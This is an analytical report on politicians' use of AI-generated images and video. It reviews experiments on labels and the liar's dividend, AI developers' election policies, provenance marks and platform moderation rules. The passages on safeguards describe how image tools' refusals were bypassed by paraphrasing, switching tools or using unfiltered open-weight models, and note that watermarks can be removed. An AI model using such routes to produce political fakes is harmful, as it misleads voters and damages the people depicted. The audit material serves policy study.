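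On average, labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A quarter of a standard deviation would move a typical person from the middle of the range of belief to about the 40th percentile. The wording made some difference:

| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First experiment: "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| First experiment: "False" | −0.23 |
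| First experiment: "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Second experiment: altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Second experiment: AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |

The plain "AI-generated" label had the smallest effect on belief and hardly changed people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post. Supporters often share politicians' images because they find them funny or satisfying, so a label that doesn't change sharing would do little to limit their reach. However, the survey measured only intentions, and labels could affect real sharing differently.

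*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out a further limitation of the study. Every image was both AI-generated and misleading, so the experiments can't show how labels affect harmless AI images or false posts with human-made pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues themselves cite research in which an AI label made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones. If platforms label all AI images but miss many real photographs with false captions, people may become too suspicious of the AI images and too trusting of the photographs.

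Labels add little to obvious fakes such as the image of Trump in papal robes. They could help with the League's fake press photographs or Sara Duterte's AI-generated student supporters. However, a reader who learns that one of the League's crime photographs is synthetic may still accept everything the party says about migrants.

The best wording for a label also depends on its purpose. In the NYU study, Michigan's label said that the video had been manipulated by technical means but didn't mention AI, and viewers mostly assumed ordinary video editing. Florida's label named generative AI but didn't call the video manipulated. Requiring labels only on deceptive uses had the least support among participants. Similarly, 73.7% of respondents in the Verasight poll favoured disclosure whenever a campaign uses AI for its messages, while 8% would limit it to misleading content. However, universal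 labels give viewers less information about whether a particular ad is deceptive.

### When politicians call real evidence fake

Deepfakes can also help politicians who neither make nor share them, through the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants learned of one of four real scandals in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were neither in office nor running for election at the time.

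In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. The statement either emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, or blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters. The table shows the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

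| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear change | +0.14 |

False claims of misinformation reliably helped politicians when scandals were reported in text. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim that the story was misinformation. Support rose across party lines, and the claims did better than silence or an apology.

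But the claims were only "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Politicians denied true stories long before AI, so some of the measured dividend may have little to do with deepfakes. They also didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some people may have wanted a reason to stay loyal, or liked a politician who fought back.

The only success against video came in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the 2021 experiment to 8% in 2022. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the change. The two samples also came from different survey companies.

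Some people reject real videos without any encouragement. In Barari and colleagues' sorting task, participants saw genuine footage of Barack Obama apparently hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Half of Republicans thought it was real, compared with 20% of Democrats. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about the coronavirus, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. A politician who calls a damaging video fake may therefore be telling supporters what many of them already think.

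Marquart, a communication researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and a colleague found that calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made people find it less credible for at least three days but didn't change their views on the policy it discussed. Extreme accusations were less convincing than mild ones.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people reacted outside a survey, in a case from Sudan. It studies replies to a tweet in which a public figure named Ardol said that a damaging recording was AI-generated, and reports that most commenters rejected this claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not produce. People who reply to a tweet are not a representative sample of the public, and this reason for trusting a recording becomes weaker as generators improve.

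Exposure to fakes may make people more receptive to such claims. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* describes an experiment with a deepfake of Obama insulting Trump. People who saw deceptively cut versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw the full video, which revealed the deception. But 36% of those who saw the cut versions were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. They were unsure about the fake itself, so the result doesn't establish that a politician who posts deepfakes makes people doubt genuine footage.

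The experiments by Schiff and colleagues ended in 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), they suggest that false claims that a video is fake could become more effective as people learn what AI can do. They also found some evidence that a fact-check can eliminate the liar's dividend. When Trump blamed AI for the White House window video, a correction was already available from his own administration.

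## AI developers' safeguards tested against the cases

Labels and fact-checks reach people who have already seen an image. AI developers can act earlier, when someone asks for the image, but they deal only with the person using their tool. Politicians often post images that strangers made, so a safeguard can work well on the maker and still do nothing about the politician's post.

### Rules on political use

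OpenAI has the most detailed rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, election interference and efforts to discourage voting. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", in words, sound or pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, not just official campaigns. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to think up slogans, summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce fake endorsements or bulk emails.

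It isn't clear how much the word "scaled" exempts. A campaign that generates thousands of tailored ads plainly breaks the rule. The Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico reading his own posts was a single item, though the committee could show it to any number of people. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists images and video among the banned messaging, so the video would probably have counted. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) notes a similar looseness, since the formal policy bans political campaigning outright while the election statement allows campaigns other uses.

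The likeness rule depends on whether the person shown consented and whether viewers would mistake the image for a real one. Trump presumably didn't mind appearing as the pope, and nobody mistook the picture for a photograph, so the rule doesn't cover it. It would cover the Spanish People's Party's false confessions, which used realistic likenesses of people who had not agreed to appear.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans three things only if the user means to deceive: impersonating a person without explicit disclosure, making misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI output as purely human work. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large. Stacy Garrity's campaign could probably have made its synthetic Josh Shapiro within these rules, since the synthetic Shapiro says in the ad that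 AI created it. Repeated violations can cause a user to lose access to the tools or to the whole Google account. Bernard found no description on Google's election page of how the company stops people from making deceptive political content with its image and video generators.

Midjourney, a small company with a popular image generator, has the shortest and broadest rule. Its *Community Guidelines* tell users not to make images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The rule was still there on 11 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, a record of changes to the company's terms. It forbids harmless campaign posters as well as forged confessions. It is unclear whether Midjourney has the staff or the will to enforce it. In March 2024 its website listed 11 employees, and its chief executive, David Holz, told users that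 he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, quotes him as adding, "I don't really care about political speech."

Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of Grok. An early 2025 version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, since replaced, told users not to mislead people about the nature and source of images. The company has tightened its rules on real people mainly in response to a different scandal. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI made this change in January 2026. It does not cover non-sexual political fakes, such as a picture of a senator in handcuffs.

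Anthropic offers no image, video or audio generator, so its election rules matter here only for the scripts and planning behind a campaign.

### Requests for pictures of politicians

In early 2024, OpenAI's image model, DALL·E 3, was supposed to decline any request for a picture of a real person, including candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US election. The figure counts requests rather than people, and many of the requests must have been jokes or idle curiosity. OpenAI didn't publish how many requests got through, so the figure shows high demand but not how well the refusals worked.

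O'Brien reports that in March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make election disinformation with four image tools, including OpenAI's. The tools produced it in 41% of tests, and Midjourney did so in 65% of its tests. Within days, Midjourney was blocking pictures of Biden and Trump, which Holz described as a temporary measure.

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025), from Princeton University, is the more systematic audit. The researchers turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 image requests. Because the requests were based on real headlines rather than known conspiracy theories, they were closer to what an ordinary user might ask for. The researchers sent all 400 to three tools every week from August to the end of November 2024.

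| Tool | Requests | Blocked | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 7,200 | 17% | Mostly 15–20% each week |
| Stability AI | 7,200 | 15% | Almost none until late October, then about 64% |
| StarryAI | 7,200 | 0% | No blocking |

The 15% for Stability AI is an average that matches no single week. The company let nearly everything through for most of the campaign, so users could make pictures of candidates throughout August, September and most of October. About two weeks before the election, it began blocking 96% of requests that showed someone on a presidential ticket, and it stopped two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy that would explain why it started or stopped.

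OpenAI's 17%, by contrast, understates the protection. When the system didn't block a request, it replaced the politician's name with a general description. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a name, usually because the system treated "Vance" as a first name. Blocking was erratic. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a paraphrase only about a quarter of the time. But a user who got past the block would generally have received a picture of an anonymous politician, which is useless for a deepfake.

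OpenAI dropped its blanket refusal to generate images of adult public figures in March 2025, when it released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. It would rely instead on the safeguards it already applied to edited photographs of people. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the change in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model.

The company's head of model behaviour defended the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that a developer's staff should not decide which pictures other people may make, and that firms tend to give imagined disasters more weight than the everyday pleasure of making jokes. OpenAI also didn't want to decide who was important enough to protect, so it set up an opt-out list for people who didn't want to be depicted.

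An opt-out list is a reasonable safeguard for a prime minister with a legal team. It would have done little for Nekima Levy Armstrong, the lawyer whose arrest photograph the White House altered, because few private citizens would think to register before they are in the news. Politicians who like AI portraits of themselves have no reason to register.

OpenAI now tries to catch harmful pictures rather than all pictures of politicians. One layer of software checks the request, and another checks any uploaded photograph and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) names political deepfakes as a growing risk because the new model's images are more realistic. In the model's standard mode, 3,112 attempts to provoke rule-breaking images produced 685 of them, and the filters caught all but 27. These figures cover every kind of harm, including gore and hate symbols.

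OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives separate results for political images. Forbidden pictures reached the user in 0.35% and 0.71% of tests with the two versions of Images 2.5, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a set of 282 test requests, which would mean one, two and three failures respectively. The rates are low, but there are far too few failures to show that the newer model is safer, and OpenAI reports no significant difference.

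The test also uses OpenAI's own policy as its standard. In about 90% of the political tests, the model produced a picture that the policy allows, and such a picture could still show a real politician in an absurd scene. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much political imagery people make with the tool. A failure rate below 1% is better protection against someone who wants thousands of fakes than against a campaign that needs one.

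No audit comparable to Princeton's covers these newer filters, and both the 2024 audits tested tools that have since changed a great deal.

OpenAI added a milder measure on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms. If a user asks for a scene of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, the system draws it as a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. This is a sensible way to stop people from faking evidence of ballot fraud without banning drawings of it. It has no effect on the obvious fantasy images that politicians share, because those are already cartoonish.

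### Marks that travel with the image

A provenance mark lets others find out later that an image came from an AI tool, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making or posting the image. OpenAI and Google each use two kinds.

C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it, is a signed record attached to the file. It can store details such as which tool made or edited the image, and the signature reveals tampering. But a screenshot copies only the picture, so the record is lost. SynthID, which Google created and OpenAI adopted in 2026, instead changes the image itself in ways that people can't see but software can detect. It carries less information, but OpenAI expects it to survive screenshots and other alterations. Bernard points out that, according to OpenAI's own guidance, a determined person can remove both.

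The difference matters most when people copy and share an image. For example, a supporter might make a video and post it on X, and another user might screen-record it and send it to a politician's staff. By the time the politician posts it, the C2PA record is almost certainly gone, but the SynthID mark may remain. OpenAI has previewed a public website that checks images for OpenAI's marks, and Google's Gemini chatbot checks uploaded images, video and audio for SynthID, so a journalist can test a politician's post without the politician's help.

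Such a check could have exposed the White House's alteration of the Levy Armstrong photograph even if nobody had posted the original, as long as the White House used a tool that adds a durable mark. Nobody has established which tool it used.

A mark on an AI-generated image can't show who made the image, whether it is misleading or who posted it first. A missing mark proves even less, because the image could be a real photograph, the output of a generator that adds no marks, or an image whose mark someone has removed. The lack of a watermark therefore can't refute a politician who dismisses genuine footage as AI. To disprove the claim, the camera or the publisher would need to have signed the footage, which C2PA also allows.

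### Investigations and account bans

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic employ investigators who look for covert operations, and since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it closes. After that year's US election, it reported finding no sign that operations using its models had gone viral or built lasting audiences. Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations doesn't mention any that used Google's own AI products.

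Investigators find covert operations largely through signs of concealment, such as groups of accounts that work together while pretending to be unconnected. A party that makes a video for its official account shows none of those signs. An agency that produces attack ads probably looks to the developer much like one that advertises consumer products, so the developer would have to look for campaign material specifically. OpenAI's election statements give figures for refused requests and describe its work against covert operations, but they do not give the number of campaigns it has warned or suspended.

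Some evidence of weak enforcement dates from the 2024 campaign. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's rules banned building tools for that purpose. They concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce the policy. The test was small and covered ads for different kinds of voter, not deepfakes, and OpenAI has had two years to improve its enforcement.

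### The Munich accord

Technology companies made their main joint promise on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty-seven eventually signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and X. Midjourney and xAI are not among them.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) applies to recordings and pictures made with AI that are "convincing" and misrepresent how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look or sound, or what they do. It also applies to convincing fakes that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. Signatories promised to assess their models, work towards marking realistic output, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it, while taking care to protect satire and political expression.

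Nothing in this definition depends on who posts the content, so a president's deepfake could count as easily as a troll's. In practice, most of the politicians' posts fall outside it:

- Trump as pope and the sombrero video are not convincing.
- The blonde women who supposedly backed Karol Nawrocki in Poland, and the AfD's happy families, show nobody real.
- The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong is convincing and shows a real person, but she had no role in an election.

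A better match is an ad that Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released in November 2025. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, a fake Jon Ossoff in the ad supports a government shutdown and says he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. If the ad didn't disclose its use of AI, it is what the accord described, a deepfake of a candidate saying something he never said.

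But by then the accord had expired, because the companies had committed to its steps only "through 2024". In February 2025, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* described the one-year term as ending and urged the firms to replace it with something lasting. The latest activity on the Munich Security Conference's page about the accord is a round table that same month. Several signatories have kept up the practices they promised, including watermarking, but as company policy.

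It is hard to judge how well the accord's signatories kept their word, even in 2024. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to check. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compared what the signatories had reported about themselves on three occasions. Most answered a US senator's letter, but fewer than half sent a progress report for the accord's website or replied to the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

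It also left out models meant mainly for business customers. That exclusion makes sense if the danger is an anonymous member of the public with a free account, but less so for political advertising, where an agency with a business subscription may well do the work.

### Which safeguards fit which poster

The table shows how the safeguards apply to four kinds of user. The "contractor" is an agency or freelancer that a campaign pays to make material. The last column covers a politician who finds a stranger's image online and reposts it.

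| Safeguard | Troll | Covert operation | Campaign's contractor | Politician who reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive use | Slows, if noticed | Slows; justifies closing accounts | Could stop realistic fakes; allows open caricature | No effect on the politician |
| Ban on campaign material | Rarely enforceable | Slows; justifies closing accounts | Could stop, if enforced | No effect on the politician |
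| Refusing all images of politicians (OpenAI, 2024) | Stops casual users; others change tools | Slows | Slows | Stops only images the maker couldn't produce elsewhere |
| Filtering realistic political fakes | Slows | Slows | Slows; one success may be enough | Stops some fakes before he sees them |
| Drawing election-interference scenes as cartoons | Weakens fake evidence | Weakens fake evidence | Weakens fake evidence | The image is still a cartoon when he posts it |
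| C2PA record | Marks the original file | Marks, until removed | Marks, if the agency keeps the record | Usually lost by then |
| SynthID watermark | Marks | Marks, unless removed | Marks | Marks, often even after reposting |
| Investigations and account bans | Slows heavy users | Slows; the main purpose | Possible, but investigators look for concealment | No effect |

These judgements are based on how each safeguard works, because nobody has tested the safeguards on these cases. They also assume that whoever made the image used a tool from a company that has the safeguard. In August 2024, OpenAI refused to draw Trump and Harris, while Grok drew both for any paying X user. The burst of political deepfakes that followed Grok's release suggests that people mostly responded to strict rules at one company by switching to another.

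The safeguards in the contractor column have the most unused potential. Companies wrote their bans on campaign material with such customers in mind, and the bans could work if companies enforced them. Safeguards are weakest in the last column, because those that depend on punishing a customer don't work when there is nobody to punish.

### Should developers do more about named politicians?

One argument for doing more is that campaigns are easy to find. They have names, treasurers and invoices, and they publish their work. Axios reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had used AI in more than half a dozen ads against Democrats by April 2026. A company whose terms forbid campaign material could ask the committee which generator it used, or check the ads for its own watermark. When critics attacked the fake Ossoff, Collins replied, "Our team is doing it just like the White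 House," which suggests that Collins did not expect to lose an account.

Advertisers could also name the tool in the ad's disclaimer. This would do little for viewers, but the developer could no longer claim ignorance, and reporters could compare how companies treat the same conduct. Axios names several programs that Republicans use to study voters, but not the generators used to make their videos.

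In March 2026, Warner (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked AI companies to add prominent visible watermarks as well as hidden ones, and to require the same of any firm that resells their technology. He also asked them to share detection tools with platforms and trusted newsrooms, and to set up rapid channels through which journalists could check suspicious images. These measures would also help when a politician posts an AI-generated image. But the examples in his letter are a Russian operation and a robocall that cloned Biden's voice, and he wrote throughout of malicious manipulation. He described the threat mainly as hidden impostors, even though his colleagues appear in deepfakes put out by political parties.

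One of the developers' replies is that strict rules would block satire. A company that strictly enforced Midjourney's rule would ban Gavin Newsom's parodies of Trump along with every fake confession. Under milder rules, somebody has to decide whether a picture of Pedro Sánchez with a gun is a joke or a smear, and a judge in Madrid has treated the People's Party's much more realistic video as legitimate political criticism. Private companies may set stricter terms than the law does, but because a handful of firms supply most of the popular tools, those terms would determine which political jokes are easy to make. Protecting satire is a good reason not to ban caricature, but it does little to justify failing to act on realistic fakes with invented quotations, which OpenAI's rules already forbid.

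Political neutrality is a more awkward problem. Republicans sponsored 81% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by October 2026, so a rule applied equally to both parties would mostly affect Republicans. AI companies already face accusations of bias against conservatives, and Bernard recalls that Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail over a nonpartisan donation to election offices. A company would understandably rather announce that it has closed a Russian network. But an uneven result doesn't make a rule unfair. A company that enforced its rule and published its reasons and its counts for each party would be in a stronger position than one that enforced nothing.

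The third reply is that anyone turned away can use an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computer without the developer's filters. Holz predicted in 2024 that people who really wanted deepfakes would find tools tuned to specific faces that worked better than Midjourney. StarryAI, which blocked nothing in the Princeton audit, was running a modified version of an openly available model. In Governing's *Big Tech’s New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center criticises the Munich accord for not mentioning unsecured open-source systems. The accord does cover signatories' "open foundational models", but signatories can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Refusals therefore work best on people with little skill or patience. A paid contractor has more of both than the average troll, so this reply is stronger for campaigns than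 for casual users.

The last difficulty, which enforcement can't solve, is that the person who posts an image is often not the AI developer's customer. To keep Solo Avital's Gaza video off Trump's account, a developer would have had to stop a private film-maker from satirising Trump. OpenAI supports a federal bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI media about candidates, which puts the duty on whoever spreads the fake. Bernard observes that such bills don't appear to burden the companies whose models produce the fakes. That suits OpenAI, but responsibility for a repost does belong with the person who reposts.

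The safeguards that help against both trolls and politicians are those that don't depend on who is asking: filters for realistic fakes of real people, the conversion of photorealistic election scenes into cartoons, durable watermarks, and detection tools that outsiders can use. They would have made a difference to the altered arrest photograph, and perhaps to the League's invented crime pictures in Italy, but not to the picture of Trump in a fighter jet. That picture was unrealistic, as were nearly four in five of the political deepfakes that Wack and colleagues sampled. Even a watermark that survives every repost is invisible to someone scrolling through a feed, and few people will upload a picture to a checking site, so most viewers will learn about the watermark only if the platform detects it and shows them a label.

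## Platform rules when the poster is a politician

Platforms decide whether viewers see such a label, and unlike AI developers, they can act on a politician's repost. Meta and X both have exceptions that favour politicians, but these explain only part of the weak enforcement, because most of the AI images in the documented cases don't break the ordinary rules.

### What the rules cover

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes false content in only a few circumstances. Its *Misinformation* policy covers claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, some health claims, and claims that could interfere with voting, including false statements about whether a candidate is running. The voting rule would cover the fake video mentioned in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*, in which the Irish presidential candidate Catherine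 Connolly appeared to withdraw, but not the Spanish People's Party's false confessions, which didn't mislead anyone about how or when to vote.

Meta now labels most other manipulated media instead of removing it. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI-Generated Misinformation* (Čejková) dates this change to July 2024, when the company moved its manipulated-media rule out of the list of content it removes. The Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, gives the most detailed public description of the three labels Meta now uses.

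| Label | What it marks | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | AI-made content, misleading or not | Automatically for still images whose files carry AI metadata; for video and audio, if the poster discloses it |
| High Risk | Altered media very likely to deceive the public on an important matter | A decision by Meta's in-house policy team |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | A decision by Meta's in-house policy team |

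None of the three labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people, according to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*. People who try to share a post with a high-risk label see a warning first.

Facebook users must disclose realistic AI video and audio, but the rule doesn't mention still images. The White House could therefore have posted its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong there without disclosing the alteration.

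X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy forbids sharing fabricated or deceptively altered media as authentic if it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. It allows the same media when the poster isn't trying to deceive, so Trump's fighter-jet video is probably within the rules. Penalties range from limits on a post's reach to permanent suspension. In November 2025 X began to put a "manipulated media" label under some posts and to warn people who shared them, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025).

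Platforms differ in what they regulate. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group, compared five platforms and found that only Facebook and TikTok mentioned AI directly in their disinformation policies. YouTube introduced a disclosure rule for realistic synthetic video in 2024. In March 2026 it added a tool that helps public figures, including politicians, report fake videos of themselves (SentiSense, *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy*). The tool does not restrict what politicians post.

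Rules for paid political ads are stricter. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (Heller, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the platforms with disclosure rules for such ads. TikTok banned paid political ads in 2019, though a ban on ads doesn't affect free posts such as Emmanuel Macron's compilation of AI clips.

Meta (2026) requires political advertisers to disclose AI use "in certain cases" and keeps their ads in a public library for seven years. It also blocks new political ads in the last week of a US campaign, because opponents may not have time to contest new claims. But an ad shown even once before the block can keep running, so a campaign could show an AI attack ad once before the block and save most of its budget for the final weekend.

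### The same fake from two accounts

Suppose an anonymous account and a president both post the same realistic AI picture on Facebook. It shows an opposition candidate taking a bribe.

| Stage | Anonymous account | President |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic if the file still has AI metadata | Same |
| High-risk label | Possible, but few posts reach the policy team | Same rule; press coverage probably makes review more likely |
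| Fact-check outside the US | Possible | Exempt, if the picture counts as the president's speech |
| Fact-check in the US | None, but users can propose a Community Note | Same |
| Reduced distribution | Follows a false rating; sometimes starts before one | No rating to trigger it |
| Removal | Unlikely, since the picture says nothing about voting | Unlikely for the same reason |
| Account penalty | Possible for a false identity, spam or repeated violations | Possible only for repeated violations |

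The president's status helps him most with fact-checking. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers rate viral posts for Meta. If they rate a post False, Altered or Partly False, Meta may show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse it as an ad. But they aren't allowed to rate "opinion and speech from politicians". It isn't clear whether a stranger's AI picture counts as a politician's speech when he reposts it. If it does, his repost exempts the picture from rating while bringing it its largest audience.

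In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. That put the president and anonymous accounts on equal terms by removing the penalty for both. Community Notes replaced the fact-checkers, and users can propose notes on politicians' posts. As on X, a note needs support from people who usually disagree. That support is presumably harder to get for a president's post than for a stranger's, although partisans may agree more easily on whether a picture is synthetic than on a policy.

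On Meta's platforms, fact-checkers also cannot rate an image as inauthentic if it already has an AI label, though they can still rate a separate false claim in the post. Because a rating of false reduces a post's distribution and a label doesn't, a troll who admits to using AI may reach more people than one who hides it and gets caught.

Meta's *Community Standards* (2026) also let the company leave up newsworthy content that breaks its rules, if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. This exception isn't limited to politicians, but almost anything a president posts is newsworthy. The exception isn't needed for the bribery picture, which Meta would have no reason to remove.

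Anonymous accounts are much more exposed to rules about behaviour. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of destroyed buildings in Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta said that the video broke no rule and needed no label. The Board's questions about the page's administrators then led Meta to investigate them. Meta found a false identity and engagement abuse and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video.

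A politician who posted the Haifa video under his own name would have broken neither of those rules. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated.

X has a more explicit exception. An anonymous user who posts the bribery picture there may have to delete it or may lose the account. If the poster is a prominent official, candidate or registered party, X may instead leave the post up behind a notice that viewers have to click through. When it does, it also limits likes, reposts and sharing, and stops recommending the post.

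That would be a serious restriction, stronger than Meta's high-risk label. But X uses it only in "certain and rare instances". Staff must first find that the post breaks a rule, and senior leaders then choose between a notice and removal. X explains how it weighs the public interest for several kinds of violation, but manipulated media isn't among them. X is very unlikely to make exceptions for posts that interfere with voting and more likely to make them for insults in a political debate. The bribery picture could plausibly be compared to either.

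The Levy Armstrong photograph would be just as difficult to classify. It concerned the government's public role, which favours a notice over removal. But X is more likely to remove posts that could interfere with someone's fundamental rights, and this one misrepresented a woman whom the government was prosecuting.

Another of X's penalties matters only to people who post for money. Under a 2026 rule, users who post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated lose their share of advertising revenue, permanently after a second violation. The Times of Israel's *X to crack down on AI-generated war footage* points out that most users earn no such revenue and that the rule doesn't cover photographs. The penalty could discourage a content farm but would hardly affect a foreign minister.

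### Oversight Board rulings

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. The Board has taken up at least six cases of AI-generated or altered media about politics or war.

| Case | What Meta did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden appearing to touch his granddaughter inappropriately | Left the video up | Upheld in February 2024, with a call for labels |
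| Audio of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians discussing election rigging | Left the clip without a label | Board required a label |
| Serbian protest presented as a rally for Rodrigo Duterte | Left the video up without a label | Upheld, but it needed a High Risk label |
| Destruction in Haifa | Left the video up without a label | Overturned; it needed a High Risk AI label |
| Péter Magyar, then Hungary's opposition leader, complaining about robocalls | Left the video up without a label | No ruling, because the poster deleted it |
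| Scottish councillor making offensive remarks about refugees | Left the video up without a label | Board ordered removal as hate speech |

The Board has mostly preferred labels to removal. In the Biden case, summarised in AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024), it reasoned that preventing people from being misled isn't enough by itself to justify restricting speech. It repeated this in the Haifa case and called a label much less intrusive than removal.

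Meta, by contrast, has given several reasons not to label. Magyar's video appeared on 4 November 2025, about five months before the Hungarian election. It got more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the video came "well in advance of a critical event". Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) also says that the video seemed to be a joke. Almost half of the reactions were laughing ones, but people can laugh at a politician's outburst and still believe it happened.

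In the Haifa case, Meta decided it was too late for a label to be relevant. Very few fakes will qualify for a label if five months before an election is too early and a few months after a battle is too late.

Considering timing has some merit, because the damage from a deepfake in Hameleers's experiment had largely faded within a week, so a label in November might have protected few votes in April. But a politician's reputation also matters outside elections. The Scottish councillor told the Board that she had repeatedly tried to get her video removed, including by going to the police.

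An AI-generated video posted in November 2025 showed a UK councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another user reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, no human at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) lists the reasons Meta later gave for not labelling the video: no election was near, few people had engaged with it, and it was satire that reversed the councillor's real position. Meta also didn't penalise the poster for failing to disclose the use of AI.

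A majority of the Board found the arguments about timing and reach "unconvincing". The reach argument would at least count against a president, whose posts reach millions. The satire argument is more useful to politicians, since Ken Paxton's campaign could also claim that its ad showing James Talarico with a crayon and a Bible is satire.

The Board was divided on the remedy. The majority ordered the video removed because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. Without that accusation, they would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority thought an AI Info label was enough, while another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels.

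The ruling therefore gives politicians little protection against fakes of themselves. If the AI-generated councillor had confessed to stealing public money, the majority's reason for removal would not have applied. The Board also found that the real councillor was due less protection from bullying because she was a public figure. On the same day, it ordered Meta to remove an AI video mocking a young Muslim health campaigner under the bullying rules. Politicians have more freedom than other users to post fakes but less protection when they appear in them, which may benefit a president with millions of followers but does not benefit a local councillor.

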